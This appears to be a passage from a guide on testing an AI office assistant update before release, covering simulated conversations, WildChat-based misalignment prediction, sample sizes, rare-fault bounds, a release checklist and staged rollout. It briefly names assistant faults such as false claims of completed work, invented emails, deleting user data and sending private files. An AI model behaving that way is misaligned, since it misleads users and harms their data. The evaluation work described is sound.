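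This method would not yet catch the office assistant's main fault. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, and the simulation covers only one response at a time. The developer would need to restore each file and give the assistant a working file tool. In a separate study of coding agents, a model that imitated the tools was much more convincing when it could access the original files and earlier tool results. Another model then correctly told the real conversation from the simulated one only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

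People outside OpenAI can't read its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), five models answered about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions of misalignment were off by a factor of 3.6 on average when the judge could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't.

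The errors were about 37 times as large for faults involving tools and longer tasks, including false claims about completed work. WildChat can therefore help an outside group compare common faults in conversation, but it would be a poor guide to whether the office assistant invents emails.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies, and their order agreed with Petri's for 53 of 55 pairs. The two tests are very different, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both may mainly measure ordinary faults such as invented facts. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Their judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured other OpenAI models.

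### How many responses a test needs

The number depends mostly on how common the fault is. To compare two models, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

responses from each, where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new fault rates. This gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Test | Old rate | New rate | Responses per model |
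|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.3% | 0.15% | about 15,600 |
| Prompts designed to trigger the fault | 20% | 10% | about 200 |

The fault rate halves in both cases, but the first test needs nearly 80 times as many responses. A program that recognises the fault can check 31,200 responses from the two models, but people realistically can't. The smaller test is quick enough to repeat during development, but it covers only the situations the developer thought of. It can't replace a test on ordinary use, where rejections fell by 90% but the fault fell by only 32%.

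The 200 responses should come from 200 different prompts. Ten responses to each of 20 prompts would provide much less information, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges shows that those 200 responses are equivalent to about 36 independent ones (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

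Counting several judges' votes on one response as separate evidence is the same mistake. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting votes separately made differences look statistically significant in 28% of cases where counting each item once did not.

For rare and serious faults, the developer will usually see no cases at all. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

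p = 3 ÷ n

If reviewers read 2,000 responses and never see the assistant delete a user's data, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 cases a month if the assistant gives a million responses a month. With 100,000 responses reviewed, the upper limit falls to 0.003%, or 30 cases a month. A fault that occurs once in ten million responses would probably not appear even in a sample of a million. The developer has to search for such faults with prompts designed to cause them, and limit the damage the assistant can do if one occurs.

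### A release checklist

The developer should write down the conditions for release before seeing any results. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason to accept a disappointing figure. For the office assistant, the list could look like this.

| Check | Who runs it | What blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the fault in new responses, using only its written description | Someone who took no part in the diagnosis | The reader confuses it with other faults |
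| Run both models on at least 200 new prompts that should trigger the fault | Someone who didn't write the training examples | No clear fall in the fault |
| Run both models on at least 15,600 recent, unselected requests | A program, with reviewers who don't know which model wrote what | No clear fall in the fault, or a rise in another |
| Run both models on 880 requests that the old model handled well | The evaluation team | Any confirmed regression |
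| Test similar requests where the old behaviour was right, such as text pasted into the message | Someone who didn't write the training examples | The new model does worse |
| Test abilities that the update was not meant to change, such as comparing two files | The evaluation team | A loss larger than a limit set in advance |
| Try to cause serious faults, such as deleting data or sending private files | Security specialists | Any confirmed case that the old model doesn't share, or that other safeguards don't stop |
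| Use the new model freely for several days | Experienced testers | A concern that nobody has investigated |

Finding no regressions in 880 requests puts the upper limit on the regression rate at about 0.34% (3 ÷ 880). Above that rate, the update would create more faults than it removed. An apparent regression may be due to chance, so the team should run the request several times with both models before counting it.

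The first check concerns the diagnosis, and the others concern the update. If the diagnosis fails its check but the new model is clearly better on everything else, the developer can still release the model but shouldn't use the same diagnosis to plan the next update. In a small company, one person may have to do several of these jobs, but whoever trained the model still shouldn't label the final responses or make the decision alone.

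Releasing the update to only 5% of users limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Another 5% should keep the old model during the same period, because a change in what users ask for could otherwise look like an effect of the update. At a million responses a month across all users, each group produces 15,600 in a little over nine days.

The developer should return to the old model at once if the new one causes a serious fault that the old one would not have caused, if the random audit shows a clear rise in the overall fault rate, or if the corrected fault is as common as it was before the update. This applies even if thumbs-down clicks have fallen. The developer must keep the old weights, system prompt and filter ready for use, since restoring only one of them may not bring back the old behaviour.

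A test becomes less reliable as developers reuse it, because each time a result affects a decision, the next version fits the test a little better than it fits ordinary use. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test or reads its questions. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing and the developer tries 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

It helps to record each use of a test and the decision that followed. Qi and Wang ran their trained models on their final 1,500 failures only once, after they had settled how to train them. The office assistant's developer can do the same with the 20% of the log set aside for final testing and passed responses from the same month. Once a result from this set has led to a change in the model, the set can still help catch regressions, but the next release needs a new set drawn from more recent conversations.
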